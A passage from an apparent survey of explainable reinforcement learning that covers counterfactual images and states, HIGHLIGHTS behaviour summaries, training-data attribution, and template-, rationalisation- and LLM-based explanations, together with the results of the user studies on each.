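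Huber and colleagues treat the problem as translation between kinds of image, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while keeping the background. Each action defines one kind, such as all the screens on which the agent goes left. To collect examples, they let the agent play with 20% random moves for variety and label each screen with the action the agent itself chose. They discard the random moves and any duplicates, then remove some examples of the common actions to balance the set. Without this cleaning, the success rate for one agent fell from 59% to 45%.

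A generator then learns to translate a screen into the kind associated with another action. Training penalises the generator if a discriminator can tell the result from a real screen, and again if the discriminator would not match the result to the desired action. A third penalty, for failing to restore the original when translating the result back, discourages unnecessary changes.

The agents took the promised action on 46% to 70% of these screens, which is much better but still leaves many false explanations. A designer can catch most of them by running the agent on each image before showing it to anyone. This check is imperfect for Atari agents because they normally receive the last four frames, while Huber and colleagues repeated one altered frame four times, which removes all movement.

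The user study used three Pac-Man agents, each trained on a different reward function. One was rewarded with the game's normal score, which is highest for eating blue ghosts. Another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third for every step it survived. Participants saw five screens per agent and chose up to two objects that mattered most to it, scoring one point for each agent they got right. Two groups also had a slider that turned each screen into its counterfactual.

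| Group | People | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals from the older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

GANterfactual-RL scored significantly higher than both alternatives. The researchers expected the older method to mislead people and tested only for that, so the study doesn't show whether 1.18 is a real improvement on 0.80.

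Each group started with 30 people. The researchers excluded anyone who gave nonsensical or hasty answers. They also excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, a rule that could not apply to the group that was shown none. The 23 people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more diligent than the 30 who saw only screens.

### Searching for states within reach

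Gajcin checked whether the states that GANterfactual-RL generates are reachable. In two small grid tasks, she searched for a sequence of actions leading to each state and found one in less than 5% of cases.

Whether a person must be able to bring about the counterfactual state depends on what they want to know. In an example from Huber and colleagues, the agent would take the quickest path to a pill if a ghost were not there. A player can't remove the ghost, but the counterfactual image still shows what the agent is avoiding. Someone who wants the agent to act differently needs a state they can bring about.

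Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, look for such states by simulating sequences of actions from the current one. They give each sequence a weighted sum of three costs:

- the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1
- 1 minus the probability that the agent's policy would take those actions
- 1 minus the probability that the agent then chooses the desired action

A tree search extends the most promising sequences, and the method returns the state with the lowest total among those where the agent picks the desired action.

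Suppose the delivery robot can wait at the depot while the floor dries. If it chooses the short corridor in 8 out of 10 simulations after waiting three times, the third cost is 0.2. The second cost will be high, though, because a robot that loses a point for every step rarely waits. Lowering the third cost often raises the second, since reaching a state where the agent acts differently tends to require actions it wouldn't choose.

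Gajcin and Dusparic compared the two methods in a small grid game in which an agent has to shoot a dragon, but trees and walls can block the shot. The 63 people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals predicted 76% of the agents' actions correctly, against 71% for the 58 who saw those from GANterfactual-RL. The difference was significant, but GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, not grids. Every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether either method helps.

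### Simulating the user's alternative

People often have a different course of action in mind, not a different situation. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn that alternative into a policy, simulate it and compare the results. Someone might ask an agent in a grid why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the person mentioned:

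Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t represents the agent's learned values and Q_I represents the bonus, which shrinks with distance from the current state. The alternative policy therefore follows the person's suggestion for a while, then returns to the agent's usual behaviour.

A model of the environment predicts the states each policy leads to. Small classifiers translate these states into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to a trap", and the explanation mentions the consequences unique to one policy.

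Van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating only the most probable course of events, which would be misleading for the delivery robot. The most probable short trip ends in a delivery, so the comparison would leave out the falls and make the detour look like a mistake. Simulating 100 short trips would show about ten falls.

In a pilot study, 82 people chose between pairs of example explanations. They tended to prefer explanations with more information, and explanations of the agent's strategy over those of a single action. The study did not test whether they understood the agent.

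Later work compares two agents. Gajcin and Dusparic's 2022 review describes a method that runs both, finds states where they disagree and simulates each agent from those states. It keeps a disagreement only if both agents are confident and place similar values on the starting state and on the states they reach. This is meant to separate differences in preference from differences in skill. One resulting explanation lists whether a driving agent prefers larger or smaller values of five quantities, including its heading and steering angle. Most passengers would make little sense of that list.

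### A simulated bike-sharing network

Most of these tests use games or small grids. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that includes four counterfactual methods, and tests it on a more realistic task. An agent moves bikes between five stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent's state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

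Two of the methods are faster versions of RACCER. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision ("if the floor dries, the robot will take the short corridor"). RACCER-Rewind looks for changes to past actions ("if the robot had waited, it would have taken the short corridor").

| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Possible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
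| GANterfactual-RL | More than half a day | Under a millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

The impossible states break rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The RACCER methods avoid these states because they only visit ones that the simulator can produce, but few people would wait 35 seconds for each answer. In a simulated driving task, Gajcin found that even the faster versions needed more than seven minutes.

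All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 states tested. This was easy because any different action counted, and an action specifies two stations and a number of bikes. Moving nine bikes instead of ten would count but would not help a manager who wants to know why a particular station got none. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

### How user-friendly counterfactuals are

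Gajcin and Dusparic call counterfactuals user-friendly because they change few features, give advice people can act on, and match how people naturally reason. Measured results only partly support these claims.

In the bike-sharing task, even the method that changed the fewest features altered about 12 of the 38, which is a lot for a manager to compare. RACCER is designed to give advice that people can act on. Participants found its explanations more useful, detailed and complete than those from GANterfactual-RL, but not significantly more actionable.

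People did not necessarily like the explanations that helped them. In the Pac-Man study, participants who saw only the original screens rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from those who saw the older method's counterfactuals. The GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents best but was no more satisfied than the others. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the images.

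Contrasts can also take extra effort to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, had people memorise the simple policy of an agent called "Alice", then predict another agent's moves in a maze. Participants used decision trees that either gave every action or said "same as Alice" where the two policies agreed. Among the 51 people analysed, performance was never significantly better with the contrastive trees, even when they were about half the size, and people were slower with them when both trees were large. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have added to the mental load. The study contrasted whole policies, so the result may not apply to a picture of one altered state.

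Counterfactuals did not help people choose the right agent for a job either. In the Pac-Man study, neither kind of counterfactual made a significant difference when participants picked an agent to score points or to survive. In the dragon game, people chose correctly between two agents 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, when guessing would give 50%. Huber and colleagues suggest that such choices also require knowledge of the task. An aggressive Pac-Man agent can eat blue ghosts and outscore one that survives longer, but many people assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

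## Summaries of behaviour and examples from experience

A building manager choosing between two delivery robots wants to know how each behaves over weeks of trips, which an explanation of a single action can't show. Watching recordings would help, but a robot spends most of its time moving along ordinary corridors, and someone who watches for an hour may still miss the few moments that matter. Amir and Amir (2018) present HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that makes a short video of an agent's behaviour, which they compare to the videos that sports scouting agencies cut from a player's games.

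### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

HIGHLIGHTS looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. It scores each state by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This score equals the weight that VIPER uses when it copies an agent into a decision tree, provided the agent always takes its best action. The depot therefore scores 2 again, and the spot beside the staircase scores 36. A spot in a wide corridor, where keeping left is worth 5.0 and keeping right is worth 4.9, scores 0.1.

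The algorithm runs the trained agent in simulation and builds the summary as it goes:

1. It scores each state the agent reaches.
2. If the summary has room, it adds the state. If not, the state replaces the lowest-scoring one in the summary, provided its own score is higher.
3. It saves the states just before and after as a clip, so that viewers can see the context.
4. It skips a set number of states before considering another, so that the clips don't overlap.

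The highest-scoring states may all look alike. Suppose the summary has room for two clips and contains the staircase, with a score of 36, and the depot, with a score of 2. The robot then reaches another staircase, which scores 37. HIGHLIGHTS drops the depot and shows two staircases. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state's score with that of the most similar state in the summary, so the second staircase replaces the first and the depot stays.

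### Choosing a Pac-Man player from clips

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Each summary had five clips with the score hidden. The clips came from HIGHLIGHTS, random moments or the beginning of the agent's play.

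The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Among individual pairs of agents, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair with the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best and worst agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Participants' comments suggest that the best agent took more risks early on, which made it look reckless.

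In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the 200-game agent included a clip in which a ghost caught Pac-Man, and participants often mentioned this.

Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

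### What the clips leave out

HIGHLIGHTS selects unusual moments, so its clips can mislead people about an agent's ordinary behaviour. A manager who watches five clips of a robot near staircases might think it is in danger for most of the day, even if it passes a staircase on only one trip in fifty. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is. A designer could do this by labelling each clip with how often its situation occurs and adding a few random clips for comparison.

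*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the clips with the largest gaps as representative of an agent's best performance, and looks for other moments that reveal its limitations. The clip of the ghost catching Pac-Man shows that large-gap clips aren't always flattering. But the scores come from the agent's own Q-values, so the summary can miss its most serious mistakes. Suppose builders add a staircase after the robot is trained. The robot estimates 5.0 for one turn and 4.9 for the turn that leads down the stairs. The spot scores only 0.1, so the summary leaves it out, although it may be the most dangerous place in the building.

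Viewers may also learn very little from a state with a large gap. In a small version of Pac-Man, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the formula picked out states with Pac-Man right beside food. Whether Pac-Man eats the food or turns away makes a big difference to the return, but few viewers would need a clip to predict what the agent will do.

The lowest Q-value is also unreliable when an agent has many actions. In the Atari version of Pac-Man, Huber, Weitz and André (2021) found that agents largely ignored some of the nine joystick actions, so the Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low. The researchers replaced the lowest Q-value in the formula with the second highest. This changes which moments count as important. If the robot stands beside a staircase with two safe turns worth 5 each and one fatal turn worth −31, the original formula gives 36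 and the new one gives 0.

People comparing two agents may learn more from moments when the agents would act differently, so *I Don't Think So* (2021) selects clips of those moments. Two robots that both avoid every staircase could have almost identical HIGHLIGHTS summaries, even if one always takes a slippery corridor and the other never does.

### Clips from which viewers can work out the rest

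Another approach is to choose clips that enable viewers to predict what the agent will do in situations they haven't seen. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, do this by modelling how a viewer's beliefs about the reward function change:

P(θ | clips) ∝ P(θ) × P(clip 1 | θ) × P(clip 2 | θ) × …

Here θ is one possible reward function, P(θ) is how likely the viewer thought it was at the start, and P(clip | θ) is how likely the viewer thinks an agent with that reward function is to behave as in the clip. The algorithm picks the clips that most raise the probability the viewer gives to the true reward function.

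Suppose a viewer knows everything about the delivery robot's task except F, the penalty for a fall. The short route is worth 6 − 0.1F, and a long route of n steps is worth 10 − n. If a clip shows the robot taking a long route of four steps, the viewer learns only that F is above 0. If the robot takes a long route of six steps, F must be above 20, and if it refuses a long route of eight steps, F must be below 40. The viewer can use the last two clips to predict the robot's choice for every route length except seven steps, where the two routes are equally good.

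HIGHLIGHTS would rank these clips in nearly the opposite order. The four-step choice has a gap of 3, while the six-step and eight-step choices have gaps of 1. Close decisions show how an agent trades one thing against another, but they score low because neither option is much worse.

Huang and colleagues tested their method with a simulated self-driving car. After watching examples of its driving, participants had to identify its behaviour from four options in each of six new situations. A perfectly logical viewer would need just one example, because only the true reward function would produce exactly that path. Real viewers can't make such fine distinctions, so the researchers tried several models of less exact viewers. The best model assumed that people rule out a reward function only if it would have led to a visibly different path. Examples chosen with this model worked significantly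 better than the single example, but not significantly better than random ones.

In most difficult situations, the car had two possible strategies, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. Huang and colleagues then noticed that people who had seen only one strategy did worse on tests of the other than people who had seen neither, apparently because they assumed that the car always did what they had seen. When the researchers added examples to cover every strategy, their method did beat random examples, though only narrowly (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

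### How viewers draw their conclusions

Viewers may predict an agent's actions without thinking about its rewards. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compare two ways of making predictions from clips. In inverse reinforcement learning, a viewer infers what the agent is rewarded for and then predicts what it would do to earn those rewards. In imitation learning, the viewer finds the clip most similar to the current situation and expects the same action.

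Viewers who imitate a clip and viewers who infer the robot's rewards from it can make different predictions. Suppose they have seen the robot take a six-step route to avoid a slippery corridor, and now see the same floor plan with a dry corridor. Imitators will probably predict the long route, but viewers who have worked out that the robot was avoiding falls will correctly predict the short one. Imitators therefore need clips that resemble the situations they'll be asked about, while viewers who infer rewards can learn more from a few close decisions.

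In computer simulations, summaries generally worked best when the simulated viewer reasoned the way the summary was designed for. Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict nine of an agent's actions. In one task, the agent chose HIV treatments from six blood measurements, with the medical names disguised. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured squares.

| Task | Correct with clips for imitation | Correct with clips for inferring rewards | Correct by guessing |
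|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching the new patient to a similar example, and only one person described reasoning about rewards. Clips chosen for people who imitate examples therefore suited these participants better. In the grid task, 27% described reasoning about rewards and 15% described imitation. Those who reasoned about rewards predicted correctly 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who imitated, but even for them the type of summary made no difference.

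A designer therefore can't assume that people reason the same way for every audience or task. Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more when a subject is unfamiliar, which would mean a newcomer and an experienced dispatcher need different clips of the same robot.

### Combining clips with explanations of single decisions

Clips show what an agent does but not why, so two sets of experiments added an explanation of each decision. Both used the same design to test whether the selection of states or the explanations helped. Participants saw either important states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or a random sample of states, with or without the explanations.

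*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues) added saliency maps to clips of three Pac-Man agents with different reward functions. The 133 participants chose the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy and picked the better player from each pair of agents. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) instead added bar charts that split each Q-value by type of reward. Participants said which of two rewards an agent prioritised, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane.

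| Experiment | People | Effect of choosing important states | Effect of the added explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man with saliency maps | 133 | Better choice of objects | No significant effect |
| Highway driving with reward bars | 127 | No significant effect | Better ranking of priorities |
| Pac-Man with reward bars | 159 | Better ranking, but only without the bars | Better ranking of priorities |

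In the saliency study, the benefit came from the choice of clips. Most participants didn't mention the saliency maps when they justified their answers, and one wondered whether an agent that "looked" around more was better or worse than one that focused on a small area. The maps were also hard to follow in a moving video. Participants given both the maps and the important clips tended to describe strategies better, but the difference was not significant.

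In the studies with bar charts, the benefit came from the bars, and adding states chosen for their importance brought no significant overall improvement. The combination did seem useful when an agent's priorities were close. For example, one driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People shown the bars and important states ranked these correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people shown the bars and random states, but the margins of error overlap.

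The task favoured the bars, because participants asked which reward matters more could compare the bars' heights. Participants who saw saliency maps had to infer what an agent was trying to do from what influenced it. The bars also came with still images instead of videos, so the groups differed in more than the explanation. Septon and colleagues used the hybrid reward architecture, so the bars show the numbers the agent compares, but not necessarily the rewards it will collect.

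Huber and colleagues point out that every study of explanations for single decisions must choose which decisions to explain. If a saliency map or bar chart seems to work well, the choice of examples may be part of the reason.

### Asking for clips and correcting wrong ones

With all these methods, the designer or an algorithm decides what people see. ASQ-IT lets viewers search for clips themselves. A user describes how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between, and the tool translates the description into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. It then searches recordings of the agent for matches. For the delivery robot, a manager could ask for every trip that begins at the depot on a dry day and ends at the office without passing through the short corridor. A long list of results would show that the robot avoids the corridor even when it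 is safe.

In user studies, people without technical training could write such queries, and the tool helped them identify faulty behaviour. Its main limitation is that users have to suspect a problem before they can look for it. Somebody also has to define the query terms, such as "dry", and the tool can find only events that occur in the recordings.

Viewers can also practise predicting the agent and learn from their mistakes. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), participants watched a robot in two small grid tasks and then predicted its path in new layouts. One group only made predictions, while a second also explained them. A third group first saw a wrong path, chosen from mistakes that people had made in an earlier study, and had to explain and correct the error. For the delivery robot, a useful wrong example would show it taking the eight-step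 route, since many people would expect it to always avoid the slippery floor.

Schoolchildren who correct errors in mathematics often remember the material better, so Narayan tested participants again after 24 to 36 hours. The group that only made predictions did slightly worse on the second test than on the first, while the other two groups improved. Narayan presents this as a sign of better retention in those two groups, but the results did not statistically support any of the thesis's six hypotheses. Only 39 people took part and 30 returned, with 8 to 12 in each group. The idea remains plausible, but Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

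Of the 25 people who had to write down their reasons, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and penalties, and only two mainly copied earlier examples. Those who thought about rewards generally predicted the robot's behaviour better, as in Lage and colleagues' grid task. The grids' simple features, such as a coloured square that takes energy to cross, may have encouraged this way of thinking.

### Tracing behaviour back to training

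Some methods look for the training experiences responsible for an agent's behaviour, which clips of the finished agent don't show. Milani and colleagues describe one by Gottesman and colleagues, which finds the individual steps whose removal from the data would change the agent's Q-values the most.

Suppose the delivery robot's estimate for the short route comes from ten recorded trips, one of which ended in a fall. Removing that trip would raise the estimate from 3 to 7, and the robot would switch to the short route. Removing one of the safe trips would lower the estimate only to about 2.6, and the robot would still take the detour. A developer can see that the detour depends on one accident and collect more data before relying on it.

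This stops working when many experiences support the same conclusion. With 100 falls in 1,000 trips, removing any one fall raises the value of the short route only to 3.04, so no single fall changes the robot's choice, although together they determine it. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore remove groups of whole trajectories from the training data, train a new policy on the rest and see which decisions change.

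Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, adapt this idea to agents with several objectives, such as speed and saving energy, whose users set the balance between them. TREX works in five steps:

1. It records the trained agent at one setting, such as equal weight for both objectives.
2. It cuts the recordings into short overlapping pieces of 20 steps.
3. It groups similar pieces into clusters, each of which should represent a type of behaviour.
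4. It trains one copy of the agent on all the pieces, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.
5. It compares how well the copies do on each objective.

For half-cheetah, a simulated running animal, leaving out one cluster raised the reward for speed from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the reward for saving energy from 2,129 to 1,813. Videos showed that the omitted behaviour was small, slow hops, which is consistent with both changes. The paper's discussion states this result the wrong way round, but its table and videos agree with each other. Leaving out a cluster of longer, faster strides had the opposite effect.

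TREX uses recordings of the finished agent, not the data the agent learned from, so it can show that slow hops save energy but not which experiences the agent learned to hop from. It also explains copies of the agent, which may differ from the original. For a simulated swimming robot, the copy trained on all the pieces scored 69.8 for speed at one setting, while the original scored 51.3, a gap nearly as large as the biggest effect of leaving out a cluster. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that the copying needs improvement, and they did not test the explanations on users.

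Training records can also help people who don't want to change the agent. Dataset Similarity Explanation searches the records for a moment similar to the current one and shows what happened next. When the delivery robot turns into the long corridor, a visitor might see a recording of an earlier trip in which it made the same turn and delivered a parcel five steps later. The visitor doesn't need to understand Q-values, and the recording shows a real event instead of a simulated future.

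How well this works depends on what counts as similar. Two views of the depot can look almost identical even if the short corridor is wet in one and dry in the other. A recording from early in training may also show exploratory behaviour that the robot has since abandoned. Because the method shows only one past outcome, a dispatcher who asks about the short corridor will usually see a successful delivery. Showing ten similar moments side by side would make the dispatcher more likely to see a fall, although more than a third of such sets would still contain none.

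## Explanations in words and in conversation

People who watch a clip of the delivery robot turning into the long corridor have to draw their own conclusions. A sentence can state the conclusion, and someone who isn't satisfied can ask another question. Programs produce such sentences by filling in templates, imitating what people said while doing the same task, or using a large language model. The fidelity of an explanation depends on what connects its words to the agent's decision.

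### Templates filled from the policy

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed algorithms that let a robot describe its own policy and answer general or specific questions. They work for hand-written rules and for policies trained by reinforcement learning, and one use is helping non-experts find faults.

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "I take the long route when ___". To fill the gap, a program needs a list of conditions that people understand and that it can check in any state. It can then run the policy in many states and look for the shortest combination of conditions that holds in exactly the states where the policy chooses the long route.

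Suppose the robot works on four floor plans, with long routes of 4, 5, 6 and 8 steps, and the short corridor can be slippery or dry on each. The robot takes the long route in three of these eight situations, when the corridor is slippery and the long route has 4, 5 or 6 steps. If the list includes "the short corridor is slippery" and "the detour adds at most three steps", the program can fill the gap exactly. If the designer left out the second condition, the program's best answer is "when the short corridor is slippery", which is wrong when the long route has 8 steps.

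The policy's own choices determine what fills the gap in the template, so the program can also count the exceptions. But a template can't express a reason that its designer didn't anticipate. Milani and colleagues likewise write that templates are usually clearer than free text but restrict what an explanation can contain.

### Rationalisations learned from people

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, instead explain an agent's behaviour in the words a person might use if they had done the same thing. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river on floating logs. They used 225 pairs of actions and remarks to write a grammar that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a neural network, of a kind used for translation, to turn a situation and an action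 into a sentence.

On three maps, between 69% and 80% of the network's sentences were of the type the grammar would produce in that situation. Always using the most common type would have matched 17% to 20% of the time. These figures show that the sentences suit the situation, but not that they give the agent's reasons.

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a later version of the network on players' actual words. The game paused after each move so the player could explain it aloud. One network received only the area around the frog, which is all an agent needs to play well, and another received the whole board. Participants preferred the more detailed rationales when the context allowed for them. However, if the agent plays using only the smaller area, a network that receives the whole board can cite a log that was not in the agent's input.

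These words are connected to the agent's decision only through the situation and the chosen action. Suppose a caretaker who carries parcels says, "I went round so I wouldn't leave footprints on the wet floor." A network trained on such remarks could produce the same sentence for the delivery robot, even though the robot's reward function has no term for footprints.

Ehsan and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that people often lack full access to their own reasons, but others still learn something from the justifications they give. They also value speed, and suggest adding other methods when someone needs a more accurate account. Milani and colleagues cite this work when they warn about plausible explanations.

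In the 2017 user study, 53 people imagined depending on a robot to fetch their food, and watched three robots behave identically. One gave rationalisations, one only announced its moves and one displayed numerical values. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the rationalising robot, and one wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Since the behaviour was the same, only the way the robots expressed themselves can explain the difference. Ehsan and colleagues proposed adding more and more errors to the rationalisations in future studies to find out when people's confidence would fall.

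### TalkToAgent

Language models can write about almost any situation without remarks collected for the purpose, but they need information about the agent. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supplies it by having language models run other explanation methods and put the results into words.

Their agent controls four connected water tanks in a simulation. It sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the water in the two lower tanks at levels chosen by an operator. Each pump affects several tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other. The system handles five types of question:

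| Example question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which measurement influenced the pumps most at this moment? | Approximate Shapley values |
| What is the agent trying to achieve in the long run? | Expected rewards, split by type and time |
| Why not hold the pumps at certain voltages for a while? | Simulation with those voltages |
| Why not act more conservatively? | Simulation with a smoother version of the agent's actions |
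| What if a simple on-off controller took over? | Simulation with a newly written policy |

TalkToAgent has five components, all of which use the language model GPT-4.1 with different instructions. Suppose an operator asks what would happen if an on-off controller ran the pumps between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds, setting each one to 8 or 1 depending on whether a tank's level is too high or too low. The system then works as follows:

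1. **Coordinator.** It selects the method and extracts details such as the times. If no method fits the question, it returns an error.
2. **Coder.** It writes the on-off controller as a short program.
3. **Debugger.** If the program crashes, the debugger suggests a repair and the coder tries again.
4. **Evaluator.** Once the program runs, the evaluator compares the resulting actions with the request. It rejected one program because a pump was not always at its maximum when a tank's level was below 0.2. A rejection also goes to the debugger, and the system gives up after about ten attempts.
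5. **Explainer.** It receives the question, the simulation results and a description of the tanks, and writes a short answer to accompany the charts.

The answer was that the on-off controller let one level drop sharply, made the other overshoot and earned less reward than the agent.

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions they had generated. With GPT-4.1, it chose the right type of method for 97.5% of them when its instructions included a few examples, and for 96.6% without examples. GPT-4.1 also extracted every detail correctly. With the smallest model they tried, the coordinator chose the right type for 88.7% and 85.0%. These figures show that the system usually runs the right analysis, but they don't measure whether its answers are accurate or help anyone understand the agent better.

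The evaluator checks the generated program, but nothing checks the explainer's sentences. One answer included the claim that the agent's actions were "superior for maintaining stability" in the system, based on a comparison with fixed voltages held for 200 seconds. A single comparison can't support such a general claim. The explanations also depend on the numbers the explainer receives. Kim and colleagues report that one answer changed slightly after they corrected an error in the Shapley calculation, although their main conclusions stayed the same.

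Translating everyday words into calculations can also change a question. For a "conservative" alternative, the system calculates

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the agent's action at time t, a′ₜ is the altered action and α is between 0 and 1. If the agent raises a voltage from 2 to 6 and α is 0.3, the altered voltage rises to 3.2 and then 4.04. "Conservative" therefore means changing slowly. An operator who meant "keep the tanks well below overflowing" would get a fluent answer to a different question.

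### Summaries of whole policies

TalkToAgent explains individual decisions or short periods. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use a language model to summarise how an agent behaves across many episodes. Their system, SySLLM, first converts each recorded step into text describing what the agent observed and did. The language model then looks for recurring patterns. If the record is too long, the model summarises parts of it and then combines the summaries. SySLLM generates several versions of the summary and keeps one that is moderately similar to the rest, to avoid one that is too generic or too unusual.

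One agent could see only a small area while looking for a key to unlock a door. According to its summary, it moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, following the wall on its right.

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who had worked with reinforcement learning to watch two-minute videos and write their own summaries. On average, SySLLM covered 84% of the students' points, and the students supported 84% of SySLLM's points, counting partial matches as half. All the students rejected SySLLM's claim that one agent frequently checked for nearby walls. This is good evidence that the summaries describe visible behaviour, but the students, like SySLLM, could not see the agents' reasons.

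In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants then used either a summary or clips to identify an agent among three videos, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read a summary were significantly more confident than those who watched clips, but not significantly more accurate.

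One participant said the summary explained why the agent seemed to turn at random corners. But the language model had only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. It could identify a pattern in the turns, but any reason it gave for them was a guess.

### Grounding the words in a decision tree

Giving the language model something computed from the policy can reduce guessing. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, train a decision tree to copy the agent. For each decision, they give the language model the path through the tree, which lists the conditions that led to the action.

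They tested this in a simulated rescue task where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room first, while others dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. In some states, both strategies led to the same action. When GPT-4 had only a description of the task, or a sample of the agent's past states and actions, it tended to assume that the agent was using the second strategy. For agents that explored first, it identified the strategy in none of the 20 ambiguous cases. With the tree's path, it identified the strategy in 18, but the agent's specific goal in only 7.

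Twenty-nine university students then predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation, and compared pairs of explanations.

| Alternative to the path-based explanation | Odds of a correct prediction with the path-based one | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 times as high | – |
| Language model given past states and actions | 14 times as high | No significant difference |
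| Template listing the same path | 18 times as high | Path-based |
| Human expert's explanation | No significant difference | Human expert's |

The template contained the same conditions as the language model's explanation, so the better wording made a difference. Taken at face value, the ratios also suggest that people predicted worse with the template, or with the explanation based on past actions, than with no explanation.

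The results also support the objection that fluent words can mislead. Participants liked the explanations based on past actions about as much as the path-based ones, even though their predictions were far worse with the former. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still preferred it because it could have been true of another policy. When participants marked statements they thought were false, their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors. The study is small, but it gives designers little reason to rely on users to catch mistakes.

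Zhang and colleagues used hand-written policies so they would know the agents' true reasons. With a trained network, the tree would be only a surrogate, and they accept that the explanation might not reflect how the network decides. They argue that such an explanation can still be useful, just as people's rough ideas about their pets' motives help them predict what the pets will do.

### Explaining from the record or from memory

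A language model's explanation may also repeat information about the task from its training data. To test this, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, asked three models to explain failed landings in Lunar Lander, a standard exercise that probably appears in the models' training data. They then repeated the test after removing the game's name and reversing the order of the numbers that describe the spacecraft.

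When the game was disguised, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while their scores for helpfulness and conciseness stayed similar or rose. This suggests that both models had partly relied on prior knowledge. Explanations from DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure, including correctness. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 judged the explanations, although one of the researchers also reviewed them all. Newer models may behave differently.

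A language model's prior knowledge is a problem when the agent it is explaining behaves unusually. Its training text describes wet floors as dangerous, so the model might cite the water even if the delivery robot avoids the corridor because of the warning sign.

### Checking the claims

Another safeguard is to test the finished explanation. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a method that extracts rules from an explanation's text and checks whether they are correct. For example, a program could turn "the robot takes the long route whenever the short corridor is slippery" into a rule and compare it with the robot's choices on the four slippery floor plans. The rule would be right on three and wrong on the one with an eight-step route, so the program could reject or correct the sentence before anyone reads it.

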